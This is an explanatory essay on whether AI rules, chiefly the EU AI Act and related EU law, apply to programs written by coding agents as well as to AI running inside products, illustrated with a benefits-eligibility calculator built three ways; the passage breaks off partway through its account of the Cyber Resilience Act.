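# Should AI governance cover AI used to build things, or only AI that runs in them?

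## AI inside a product and AI that helped to make it

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards and internal procedures that governments and organizations use to control how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Most of these rules apply to things, usually called "AI systems", and the typical example is a product with AI running in it, such as a program that ranks job applicants or a camera that recognizes faces. But AI can also help to make a product that contains no AI. For example, a company may have a model write the code of a payroll program, check the result, and sell the finished program. It is much less clear whether rules about AI apply, or should apply, to that program or to the way the company made it.

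An *artifact* is the finished thing that someone delivers or uses: a program, a document, a design for a bridge. *Run-time AI* operates inside an artifact while people use it. *Build-time AI* helped to produce an artifact but does not operate inside it. Both terms describe AI in relation to a particular artifact, so the same model can be run-time AI for one artifact and build-time AI for another. For example, a programming tool with a model inside it is an artifact with run-time AI. If a developer uses the tool to write a payroll program, the model is build-time AI for that program. A printed report or drawing does not run, so any AI used to make it is build-time AI.

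### From a request to released code

Developers train a large language model on enormous quantities of text until it captures enough of the relationships between words and phrases to produce new text in answer to a prompt. Code is text, so a model can also write programs. In the simplest case, it completes the line a programmer is typing. A *coding agent* is a language model equipped with tools. It edits files, runs commands and tests, reads the error messages, tries again and submits the change, with little step-by-step direction.

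Stripe's *Minions*, an account by engineers at the payments company, describes how one such agent handles a request. An engineer tags the agent in a Slack conversation about a change the team wants. The agent starts up on an isolated machine that holds Stripe's code but has no connection to the internet or the live payment systems, so Stripe lets it work without asking a person's permission at each step. It reads the conversation, looks up internal documentation and edits the code. At fixed points, ordinary scripts with no model in them run the checks that Stripe always requires. A scan for common faults takes less than five seconds, and then Stripe's test servers run a selection from more than three million tests. If some fail and no automatic repair exists, the failures go back to the agent, which gets one more try.

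Nobody has had to look at the code up to this point, though an engineer can watch the agent's actions on a web page. Now the engineer who made the request reads the result. If it looks right, the engineer opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add the change to the shared code, and asks a colleague to review it. If it looks wrong, the engineer gives the agent further instructions or fixes the code by hand. After approval, the change merges into the shared code, from which the company builds its releases, while the agent stays on its development machine. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* reports that over 1,300 pull requests merged each week are reviewed by people but contain no human-written code. They join a codebase that handles well over $1 trillion in payments a year.

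Stripe's policy is to have a second engineer review the code, but other organizations can choose otherwise. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026 on GitHub, the largest site where programmers store and share code. The sample included only public projects that belonged to an organization or had at least ten users' stars. Someone other than the author had reviewed 44% of the changes before they were merged, and the other 56% had no such review. Nearly all changes from GitHub's own Copilot agent were reviewed this way, while most from OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin were not. The sample is small, and the 56% may include changes that a developer read alone before merging, which the method cannot detect. The results still show that it is not safe to assume, in general, that a human has reviewed agent-written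 code.

Human reviews vary in how thorough they are. Li et al. (2026), who assembled a dataset of more than 930,000 agent pull requests, give an example in which a human reviewer commented on the Copilot agent's code and the agent then revised it. Another reviewer may glance at a long change and approve it. Reviewers also have more to read than before. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests touch more than one file, compared with 79% of those with no detected agent.

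### How much new code AI writes

Nobody can count AI-written code directly, because code carries no mark of its origin unless a tool or developer adds one. As a result, the figures for 2026 vary widely, and it matters what each one covers.

The largest count comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), its annual report on site activity. More than 40% of the pull requests that people and agents opened in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million pull requests in a month. Each proposed change counts once, whatever its length, and a person may have rewritten much of the draft before it was merged. But GitHub can count only the agents it detects, so it treats the figure as a minimum, as Rojas notes.

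The best-known estimate of how much code AI writes inside companies comes from asking programmers. DX, a firm that measures software teams' productivity, found in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) that 51.9% of code across more than 400 companies was AI-authored in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.4% the quarter before. DX counts code as AI-authored if AI generated it and no one did a major rewrite. Google, itself an AI developer, gives a figure of 75% for its own new code, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research. DX's data are preliminary as well as self-reported, so the near-doubling in three months calls for some caution. DX itself interprets its figure as the share of coding work that developers hand to AI, which may differ from the share of lines.

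The numbers are much lower for the open-source packages that other software depends on most. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories (project folders) and searched each commit (a saved set of changes) for an explicit declaration of AI involvement. In July 2026, 5.32% of commits had one, up from 0.48% the previous August. The gap between 5% and 40% is surely due in part to developers who don't declare their AI use, and probably also to these packages tending to be older. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found traces of coding agents in at least 72% of projects begun after late August 2025 and in about 26% of older ones. They also found many projects with no detectable AI commits, and could not tell whether their developers used no AI or hid it.

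Using AI to build software is already common, and probably the norm in new projects. An inspector who has only the finished code will often be unable to tell whether a model wrote it, so any rule that depends on this would need records from the developers.

### One benefits calculator in three versions

Public benefits are a useful example of the distinction because their rules are intricate and mistakes affect people with little money to spare. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes US states using AI for some of the work on Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, and on SNAP, the federal food-assistance program. Eligible people can lose their benefits because of a slight mismatch in the income they report on two forms.

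Suppose an agency wants a program that takes a household's size, income and circumstances and returns whether the household qualifies.

Programmers build calculator A by reading the policy manual and writing its rules as code, such as "if the household has three members and its monthly income is above the limit for three, refuse." While A runs, the computer holds that code, a table of income limits and the applicant's details.

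For calculator B, a language model reads the manual and writes the code. Someone tests the program and the agency installs it. Like A, B runs on fixed code, a table and the applicant's details, and its code might even match A's line for line. If the agency cancelled its subscription to the model, B would still give the same answers.

Calculator C has no eligibility rules in its code. It sends each applicant's details and the relevant policy text to a language model, then passes on the model's answer. The model runs while C runs, often on another company's servers.

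B is an example of build-time AI, and C is an example of run-time AI. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports experiments, begun in 2024, that tested both approaches on actual SNAP and Medicaid policy. As in C, the researchers asked chatbots questions, such as whether a person in Alaska with a gross monthly income of $1,975 and a net income of $1,760 qualified for SNAP. Two evaluators scored the answers, and those about income scored lowest on being current and state-specific, at 3.8 out of 5. As in B, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an extract from Georgia's SNAP manual and asked for a program that would determine an applicant's work-registration status. A short prompt produced a program with incorrect output, and a detailed prompt produced one with partly correct output. When the model first worked through a summary and a plain-language outline, the resulting program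 did not run. Models have improved enormously since then, so the scores are out of date, but chatbots can still give wrong answers and models can still write faulty programs.

If B has the wrong income limit, the error is in a particular line or table entry, where a tester may find it before anyone applies. Until someone fixes it, every household in the same position gets the same wrong answer. C's errors arise case by case. C can also change without anyone at the agency changing it. Digital Government Hub warns that the same prompts may draw different responses later because suppliers keep updating their models.

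Comparing A and B is awkward for AI governance because they may differ only in their history, whereas C differs from both in what is present while it runs. Anyone who wants to regulate B but not A has to explain why the history matters when the code could be identical. One possible answer is that the history helps people judge which errors to expect and how well anyone at the agency understands the code. Another is that the history doesn't matter and A deserves the same scrutiny as B.

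Real products often combine the types. Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that works on government services, has announced tools with the AI company Anthropic. The tools use Anthropic's model Claude at run time to review eligibility documents and answer caseworkers' policy questions. An agency could well use them to read an applicant's payslips and then feed the numbers into a calculator like B.

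### Code that an agent keeps rewriting

B was easy to classify because the model finished its work before the program went into use. But the code will need to change when benefits rules do. Axios reports that Medicaid and SNAP are due to introduce stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027.

Suppose the agency leaves this to a coding agent, which watches for new policy notices, rewrites the affected rules, runs the tests and releases the new version overnight, with no person approving it. Someone who applies on Tuesday is still assessed by fixed code, with no model running inside the calculator, but by Wednesday the rules may be different because a model interpreted a notice. Each calculation looks like B, but over a year the model is a regular part of how the agency decides cases. The agency could move from nightly rewriting to hourly, and then to a new program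 for every applicant, discarded after use. That arrangement is hard to tell from C, and there is no obvious point at which build-time AI became run-time AI.

Human approval is probably the most workable dividing line. If a person must accept each new version before applicants encounter it, each version is a finished artifact that someone can examine, and the agent is still on the building side. Without that step, there are no longer separate periods before and after release. Some commercial tools are already near this line but still require human approval. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reports that GitHub's Copilot automations can now learn from their own results and propose changes, which developers then approve. At Stripe, when the test system detects an unreliable test, it files a ticket with a button that starts an agent on the repair, and an engineer decides whether to press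 it. In either case, removing the approval would be a small technical change.

### What the rules cover and what they should cover

Whether the current rules on AI cover calculator B, or the use of a model to write it, depends on the wording of those rules. "AI system" is a legal term that the European Union and the various parts of the US government define differently, so the same program could be inside one definition and outside another. Some of the texts were also written with C in mind, and readers have to work out how they apply to B.

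No definition can settle whether the rules should cover B. One person might conclude that EU law leaves B out and consider this a serious gap, given how much code now reaches the public the same way. Another might read the law the same way and be content, reasoning that the agency is responsible for a wrongful refusal no matter who or what wrote the code. A person who favors covering B still has to choose between a *product rule* and a *process rule*. A product rule sets requirements for the finished calculator, such as applying the correct income limits, and could apply to both A and B without mentioning AI. A process rule sets how the agency must make the calculator, for instance by requiring a human review of every change or a record of which model wrote what.

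## Whether a program written by a model is an "AI system" in EU law

The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence is the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Apart from a separate chapter on general-purpose models, it applies only to "AI systems". If the benefits agency were in an EU country, its lawyers would first need to know whether calculator B is an AI system.

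### The definition

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system in one long sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which the EU's executive body issued on 29 July 2025 as document C(2025) 5053, divide that sentence into seven elements:

1. The system is machine-based.
2. Its designers meant it to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". A program that takes typed-in details and produces an answer by itself has enough autonomy to count.
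3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which means that it may go on learning in use. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes can still qualify.
4. It has objectives, explicit or implicit.
5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. Those outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. The outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

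Most of this definition also describes ordinary software. All three calculators run on a machine, take a household's details, and return a decision that affects whether someone gets money. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, points out that most computer programs run by themselves, so autonomy excludes very little. Whether a program counts as an AI system therefore depends almost entirely on the fifth element, inference. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) reach the same conclusion in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, and the Commission calls inference an indispensable condition.

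The fullest account of inference is in the AI Act's Recital 12. A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law that helps courts interpret the articles but imposes no duties. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons [human beings] to automatically execute operations". It uses "inference" to mean both the process of obtaining outputs and a capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The techniques that make inference possible are machine learning, which learns from data, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded.

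The exclusion of human-defined rules also appears outside the EU. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes nearly the same words from the explanatory report to the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU. Some US texts have similar wording. These passages all contrast AI with rules that people define, and none mentions rules that a model writes.

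### Why A is outside and C is inside

Programmers wrote calculator A's rules by hand from the policy manual. The Commission repeats the recital's exclusion in paragraph 40 of the guidelines, and in paragraph 46 it describes one class of excluded software, "basic data processing", which follows "fixed human-programmed rules" without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of its life. One example is a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. Calculator A is longer than such a query, but it works the same way.

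In paragraph 39, the Commission counts *expert systems* as AI systems. These programs, such as early ones for medical diagnosis, apply rules taken from human specialists, so people defined their rules too. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, describes this as a contradiction that began in recital 12 and grew worse in the guidelines. Paragraph 55 also refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", so the Commission apparently counts only some expert systems as AI. The best explanation may be that those systems work out which rules to combine, whereas A follows a path that its programmers laid down. If an agency built A on a reasoning engine, A might therefore count as an AI system, but plain if-then code should fall outside the definition.

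Calculator C is much easier to classify, because the language model that answers each case was built with machine learning. The model runs on another company's servers, but recital 12 includes AI that serves a product's functionality without being physically part of it.

### The argument for including B

No court, regulator or scholar seems to have published an answer on whether code written by a model is an AI system. The closest work, Kemper's *Bad vibes for vibe coding?*, examines model-written software under the EU's cybersecurity law for products but does not address this question. The two arguments about B below are therefore original analysis of the legal texts, and no authority supports either.

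The argument that the Act covers B has five premises:

1. A system's history counts as well as its behavior in use. In paragraph 10 the Commission divides a system's life into a *building phase*, before deployment, and a use phase. It accepts that an element of the definition may appear in one phase and be absent from the other.
2. Inference can take place in the building phase. In paragraphs 26 to 31 the Commission gives "infers" a broad meaning, and in paragraph 29 it ties the phrase about inferring how to generate outputs to that phase. Under recital 12, deriving an algorithm from inputs is a form of inference.
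3. This is what happened when the agency made B. A language model took the policy manual as its input and derived an algorithm from it, namely B's eligibility code.
4. The exclusion for traditional software does not apply. A model wrote the rules, so natural persons did not "solely" define them. They are not "human-programmed" either, and the model's work on the manual was reasoning or modelling at one stage of B's life.
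5. B meets the other six elements, just as A and C do.

It would follow that B is an AI system even though no AI runs in it. This is less strange given how spam filters are made. Developers usually train a filter, fix its parameters and only then put it to use, so a definition that ignored the building phase would miss most of what distinguishes it from a hand-written list of banned words.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Legislators set B's income limits, officials wrote them into the manual, and the model translated the manual into code. If defining a rule means deciding what it is, people defined B's rules and the recital excludes B. If it means writing the instruction that the computer executes, the model defined them. The recital uses the word "defined", while paragraph 46 of the guidelines uses "human-programmed", which makes the exclusion narrower. The guidelines are not binding,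 so the recital's wording should carry more weight.

Manuals have gaps, though. Suppose B's manual does not specify whether a student who comes home only for holidays belongs to the household. The model has to choose a rule, and if no one notices, B contains at least one rule that no person defined in either sense.

The fourth premise also does not establish the conclusion by itself, because B could fall outside an exclusion and still not infer. The claim that B infers depends on the third premise and on treating the language model's inference as B's own.

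### The argument for leaving B out

The opposing argument starts from the wording of Article 3(1), which requires the system itself to infer. The system the agency installs is fixed code and a table of income limits. The language model did infer, but it is a different system, which the Act's definition already covers. B's code is the model's output, or "content" under the definition, like a letter drafted by a chatbot, which nobody would call an AI system.

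It then cites paragraph 61, where the Commission says to judge a system by its "specific architecture and functionality". B has the same architecture as A and does the same job, so on this view, if A is outside the definition, B must be too.

The last premise is that the wide reading would cover too much ordinary software. DX estimates that AI already writes about half of companies' code, and the word "solely" sets no minimum for a model's contribution. A single line completed by a model might make a payroll program an AI system. Yet the stated purpose of recital 12 is to distinguish AI from "simpler traditional software systems". The Act's history also supports a narrower reading. Poretschkin and Naeven recount that the Commission's first draft listed methods that counted as AI, including general statistical ones. Critics objected that the list would have covered many conventional programs,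 and a later compromise draft removed it. Ebers (2024) still discusses an "overly broad AI definition" in the narrower final text when he asks whether the Act is truly risk-based.

Supporters of the wide reading can fairly argue that it would add few duties. The Commission explains in paragraph 63 that the vast majority of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements, so the payroll program would count as an AI system without taking on any obligations. In regulated fields, though, whether the Act covers a program would still depend on who or what wrote each part of it, and inspectors often cannot tell.

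### A decision tree learned from data and then frozen

The *decision tree*, an older and well-understood technique, is a good test for both arguments. It is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. A person can write one by hand, or an algorithm can learn one from past cases, and the learned tree may look exactly like hand-written code.

Suppose an agency has 100 old applications, of which officials approved half and refused half. The algorithm searches for the split that best separates the two outcomes. One common measure is *entropy*, or how mixed a group is, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each outcome. An even mixture has an entropy of 1. Suppose a split at a monthly income of €1,800 leaves 50 applications on each side, with 45 approvals below the line and 5 above it. Each side then has an entropy of about 0.47, so the split has an *information gain*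 of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The algorithm chooses the split with the highest gain, then repeats the process within each group until it meets a stopping rule, such as a minimum group size. The developers can then print the resulting decision tree as if-then rules, install those rules and delete the learning software.

The frozen tree is fixed code, like B. Is it an AI system? Poretschkin and Naeven sort systems by how far data shaped the path from input to output:

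| Level | What the data did | Example | Inside the EU definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people fixed the rules in advance | Hard-coded rules | No |
| 1 | Set the numbers in a formula that people chose | Logistic regression | Unclear |
| 2 | Selected among structures that people listed | Automatic choice of variables | Unclear |
| 3 | Built the structure itself | Learned decision trees | Yes |
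| 4 | Also shaped how the system represents its inputs | Neural networks | Yes |

They tested the scheme on credit scorecards, which are tables that award a borrower points for income, past late payments and other factors. They made two scorecards from public data on 150,000 borrowers. For the first, a tree algorithm chose cut-offs such as the income ranges, and an automatic procedure chose which factors to include. For the second, people made both choices by hand. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then set the points for both. The scorecards performed almost equally well. For borrowers with no, one, or at least two payments 30 to 59 days late, the automated card gave 8, −13 and −28 points and the manual card gave 8, −14 and −29. The income ranges differed more. Poretschkin and Naeven nevertheless place the automated card at Level 3 and the manual one at Level 1, and insist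 that classifying a system requires looking at the whole process that produced it.

This weakens the strict version of the argument against including B. If two nearly identical tables can have different legal status because of how people made them, B's resemblance to A does not settle B's status. The Act also cannot require a system to keep learning while it runs, since that would exclude the frozen tree and most trained neural networks.

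The wide reading easily covers the tree, but that doesn't prove that B belongs in the same category, because their rules came from different sources. The algorithm extracted the tree's €1,800 limit, which nobody had chosen, from past decisions, including any mistakes or prejudices in them, and there is no text to check it against. B's income limit comes from the manual, so a tester can check it there. B doesn't fit neatly into Poretschkin and Naeven's scheme, which they designed for systems that learn from data. B's rules were settled in advance, as at Level 0, but no human designer wrote the code.

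Small changes to the story would make B more like the tree. If the agency gave the language model thousands of old case files and asked for if-then rules that reproduced the decisions, the model would be doing what the tree algorithm does, and the result should have the same status. If the agency gave it no manual and simply asked for a benefits calculator, the rules would come from whatever the model had absorbed in training, which is also closer to learning than to translation.

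Human review might move it back, depending on what the reviewer does. Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that a scorecard keeps its level if an expert only merges two similar income ranges, but loses it if the expert discards the learned ranges and sets new ones. By analogy, a programmer who approves a rule invented by a model without changing it probably does not count as the person who defined it.

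B as first described, with a clear manual and a model that translated it faithfully, seems better read as outside the definition, because people had already specified what the program was to compute. I would not put the odds much above two to one, since paragraphs 29 and 46 point so directly the other way. But when the agent rewrites the calculator every night without anyone's approval, the agency is in effect operating the two together as one system. That system contains a working language model, so it falls within the definition on either reading.

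### How much weight the guidelines can bear

The argument for including B relies heavily on a few phrases in the guidelines, such as "human-programmed" and the reference to every stage of the lifecycle. Critics of the guidelines give reasons not to rely on their exact wording. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects that the February 2025 version excludes some methods that have "the capacity to infer", although recital 12 treats that capacity as the distinguishing feature of AI. It also calls bizarre the Commission's reasoning that long use of a system may indicate that it is only basic data processing. The July text kept both passages.

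Linklaters adds that "logic-based" means little as a description of AI because all programs use logic. *What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the inference test itself is vague when applied to real examples. In *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners classifying systems under the Act, users also often found it hard to tell whether the definition covered their system, though the researchers collected their data before the guidelines appeared.

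Only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can settle the meaning of "AI system", and the first cases to reach it are poorly suited to doing so, partly because none is about who or what wrote the code. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes case C-806/24, in which a Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argues that the company's automatic fee calculation falls under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The fee calculator seems similar to calculator A, so a ruling on whether it is an AI system would be useful. But Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thinks that neither this case nor another early one, C-245/25, can yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. The CJEU's *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber)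 of 18 December 2025* (2025) rejected a second request from the same company's litigation because the Bulgarian court had supplied too little information. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) reports that a Bulgarian court has also asked whether software that simulates a road accident from an expert's data is a high-risk AI system.

### What depends on the answer for a benefits program

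For most software, being classed as an AI system makes very little difference. If a shop has a model write its stock-control program, the Act will normally impose no duties relating to that program, whether or not it is an AI system.

A benefits calculator is one of the exceptions. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and point 5(a), as ICCL quotes it, includes evaluating "the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits and services". All three calculators do this. C would therefore be a high-risk system, provided it meets the conditions in Article 6, and would be subject to duties such as documentation and human oversight. A would have none of those duties. B would be treated like C on the wide reading of "infers" and like A on the narrow one. A company that supplied B and breached the high-risk rules could be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover,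 according to Data Protection Report.

Linklaters doubts that the vague definition matters much in practice, because the technology behind the most heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI. B is a counterexample, since it combines a heavily regulated use with very simple technology. Meinel and colleagues argue that technically simple software, such as the COMPAS tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, can have high-risk results. They warn that excluding such software invites *regulatory arbitrage*, or rearranging a product to escape a rule. They are especially concerned about rule-based systems that include the results of machine learning.

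An agency could do something like this with its calculator. Instead of running C, it could ask the same model to write out the rules once and install them as B, which would take the calculator out of the high-risk regime on the narrow reading. That might be an improvement, since B's errors are easier to find than C's. It would be a worse choice if the agency installed thousands of lines of code that nobody there understood. Meinel and colleagues propose identifying AI systems by "limited controllability" instead of technical complexity. On that test, B's status would probably depend on whether the agency's staff could find and correct a wrong rule, and the same question would apply to A.

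## What EU law requires when AI is used to make software

The coding agent that wrote calculator B is an AI system under the AI Act because a language model runs inside it. Lawyers can argue about whether B is one too, but the Act could still influence how B is made by regulating the agent. Two other EU laws, on cybersecurity and on compensation for defective products, apply to software whoever wrote it.

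### Why coding tools are not normally high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its *provider*, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) set out how the Commission interprets both provisions.

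Suppose a coding agent writes the program that closes a lift's doors. According to a European Commission draft, an AI system is a safety component if it is part of the product or its provider intends it to be. The agent stays on the developer's machine, so it doesn't qualify. The draft gives the example of an AI system that times a lift's doors and detects obstacles, which may count as a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone. If conventional code written by an agent had the same fault, it would cause the same injury, but neither the code nor the agent would be high-risk.

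The draft's chapter on products has no example of AI that only designs, codes or manufactures something. The nearest is a camera system that stops a factory robot when a person enters its work area. The European Commission includes it because it protects the person next to the robot, regardless of the quality of what the robot makes. AI used only to make things is possibly omitted because product law already covers how companies make them. The Commission explains that an outside body may have to assess a product's design, its production or both, depending on the procedure.

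A recent amendment gives the opposing view some support. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, added Article 6(1b), which counts AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" as safety components. Read alone, Article 6(1b) could cover an agent that puts a dangerous fault into a lift's software. But Article 3(14) still requires a safety component to belong to a product or to another AI system, and a tool that the developer uses but does not install in the lift is hard to describe as part of it.

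Under Article 6(2), whether a tool is high-risk depends mostly on how its provider describes it. An agent sold for programming is not intended to evaluate benefit applicants. However, the European Commission warns that it will treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider advertises them. This could affect vendors who sell one agent for both programming and general office work, because a customer could ask it to assess applicants directly.

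An agent built specifically to turn benefits law into code would be a harder case. The finished program evaluates the applicants, but the agent's output determines the result for every one of them. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only preparatory work. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that points a benefits official to the relevant legal provisions without analyzing the case. The rule-writing agent never sees a case either. But the exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence decisions, so the agent's vendor could not safely rely on it.

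The draft may still change. Its consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary for businesses, still calls the text a draft. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

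The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties themselves:

| AI Act duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as benefits eligibility | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
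| Marking AI output, for systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI output, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Such a change also ends the extra time allowed for public authorities' systems to comply.

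Providers of ordinary coding tools have lighter duties. Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list coding agents as covered and code auto-completion as not covered. The duty does not apply where it is obvious that the person is dealing with AI, as it usually is to the programmer who started the agent. It matters more when an agent, using an account that looks human, proposes a change to an open-source project and answers questions from the volunteer who runs it.

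The company whose programmers use the agent is a *deployer*, the AI Act's term for an organization that uses an AI system under its own authority. Under Article 4, it must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. This is normally the only duty the Act places on a company for using a coding tool. The European Parliament and Council softened the duty in the Omnibus, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

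### Marking AI output and the exclusion of source code

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. Source code seems to fit the European Commission's definition of text, which is a sequence of characters or numbers that humans can read and interpret. An inspector could use such a mark to see that a model had written a piece of code.

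But the same guidelines, issued on 20 July 2026 as document C(2026) 5054, exclude source code in paragraph 68. The exclusion applies to anything in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that a computer is meant to interpret, compile or execute, "regardless of whether it is composed of text characters". It also covers database queries, configuration files and the comments that programmers write for each other in the code. Calculator B's eligibility code and its table of income limits would normally be outside the marking duty.

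The Commission reasons that the marking duty exists to protect people from deception and manipulation and to preserve trust in what they see and read. In paragraph 67 it concludes that the duty does not target content that is unrelated to this aim and that people are not meant to perceive, interpret, verify or act on. Unlike a fake video of a politician, which may fool millions of viewers, an unmarked sorting function will fool hardly anyone.

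This is a sensible reason for leaving code out of a rule against deception, but the claim that people are not meant to verify code is too broad. At Stripe, engineers open pull requests so that a colleague can verify the code. The Commission seems to have been thinking of code's end use, which is to run on a computer. Stripe's reviewers know that an agent wrote the change, but a security auditor who opens the same file three years later may not know this.

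The larger limitation is that AI output can cause harm without deceiving anyone. If B has the wrong income limit, households lose money even if everyone knows that a model wrote B. A mark would not correct the limit, but once someone found the error, it could help investigators decide where else to look. The Commission did not consider whether code should be marked to help investigators, because Article 50(2) was not written for that purpose.

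Even a marking duty that covered code would provide only modest evidence of how the code was made. The European Commission does not require providers to keep a full record of where content came from and how people later changed it. A mark might therefore show that AI generated a file without identifying the model, the instructions or the reviewer. The Act takes account of human review for some published text, but has no equivalent rule for code. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

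Suppose the agent also writes into Calculator B the wording of the letter that tells applicants why the agency refused them. The code is exempt, but the letter is addressed to people, who are expected to act on it. The exclusion covers explanatory text that is an integral part of the code, and it is unclear whether the letter's wording qualifies. Given the rule's purpose, it probably should not qualify.

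Some intermediate products of industrial and product development are also exempt. For a film, game or advertisement, for example, the provider has to mark only the final output, not the material passed between stages of production. Paragraph 87 separately exempts strictly technical output such as engineering designs, but only if a limited group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organizations will use it and nobody intends to share it outside the company. An AI-generated design that an engineering firm sends to a client would not qualify.

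### Rules on how a high-risk system is made

The AI Act regulates development when the product is a high-risk AI system. Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into use. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the methods and steps used to develop the system and, where relevant, "recourse to pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties" and how the provider used them.

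A coding agent fits that description well. If a company used one to write part of calculator C, such as the code that collects an applicant's details and sends them to the language model, its documentation should probably include the agent. The words "where relevant" leave some room for argument, for example about a model that only completed a few lines of a login screen. Annex IV does not require the documentation to state what share of the code AI wrote or whether a person read it, but it does require test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Article 17 adds a quality management system, with procedures for verifying the design and for testing before, during and after development. These process rules apply whether a person or a model wrote the code.

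Oddly, the Act may require C's provider to document an agent's work on fairly routine code because C contains a model, but it requires no documentation if the same agent writes all of B's eligibility rules and B is not an AI system.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to make a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process "used or integrated in" that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

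The company whose language model answers C's questions clearly falls under this provision, because C's provider has integrated the model into C. The vendor of the agent that wrote C's other code may not, because the provider used the agent to make C and not "in" C. Recital 88 supports a broader reading, because it mentions tools for training, testing and integration into software, which are all development work. But it describes the provider as incorporating those tools into the AI system, which does not quite fit an agent that leaves only code behind. For ordinary code, the narrower reading, which excludes the agent's vendor, seems slightly better. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the point.

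Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU when their AI system's output is used in the EU. Code is a kind of output, so if a contractor in India has an agent write a program for a German agency, the contractor could be a deployer under the Act. Under the European Commission's guidance on transparency, a foreign deployer is covered if it foresees use of the output in the EU, but not if the output arrives through channels it could neither foresee nor control. The provision makes little practical difference to code, because it brings more companies under the Act without adding duties. The contractor would have to support its programmers' AI literacy, as a German contractor would, but would not have to review the code.

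Research exemptions and the duties on makers of general-purpose models do not change this result for a finished business program.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, regulates the cybersecurity of products and includes some requirements about process. It covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report security problems applies from 11 September 2026 and includes products already on the market.

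The duties fall on the *manufacturer*, which includes a company that has someone else develop a product and then sells it under its own name. A company therefore remains responsible if it leaves all the programming to an agent. Several of the duties matter particularly when nobody has read the code:

- The manufacturer must assess the cybersecurity risks and take the results into account from planning through to maintenance.
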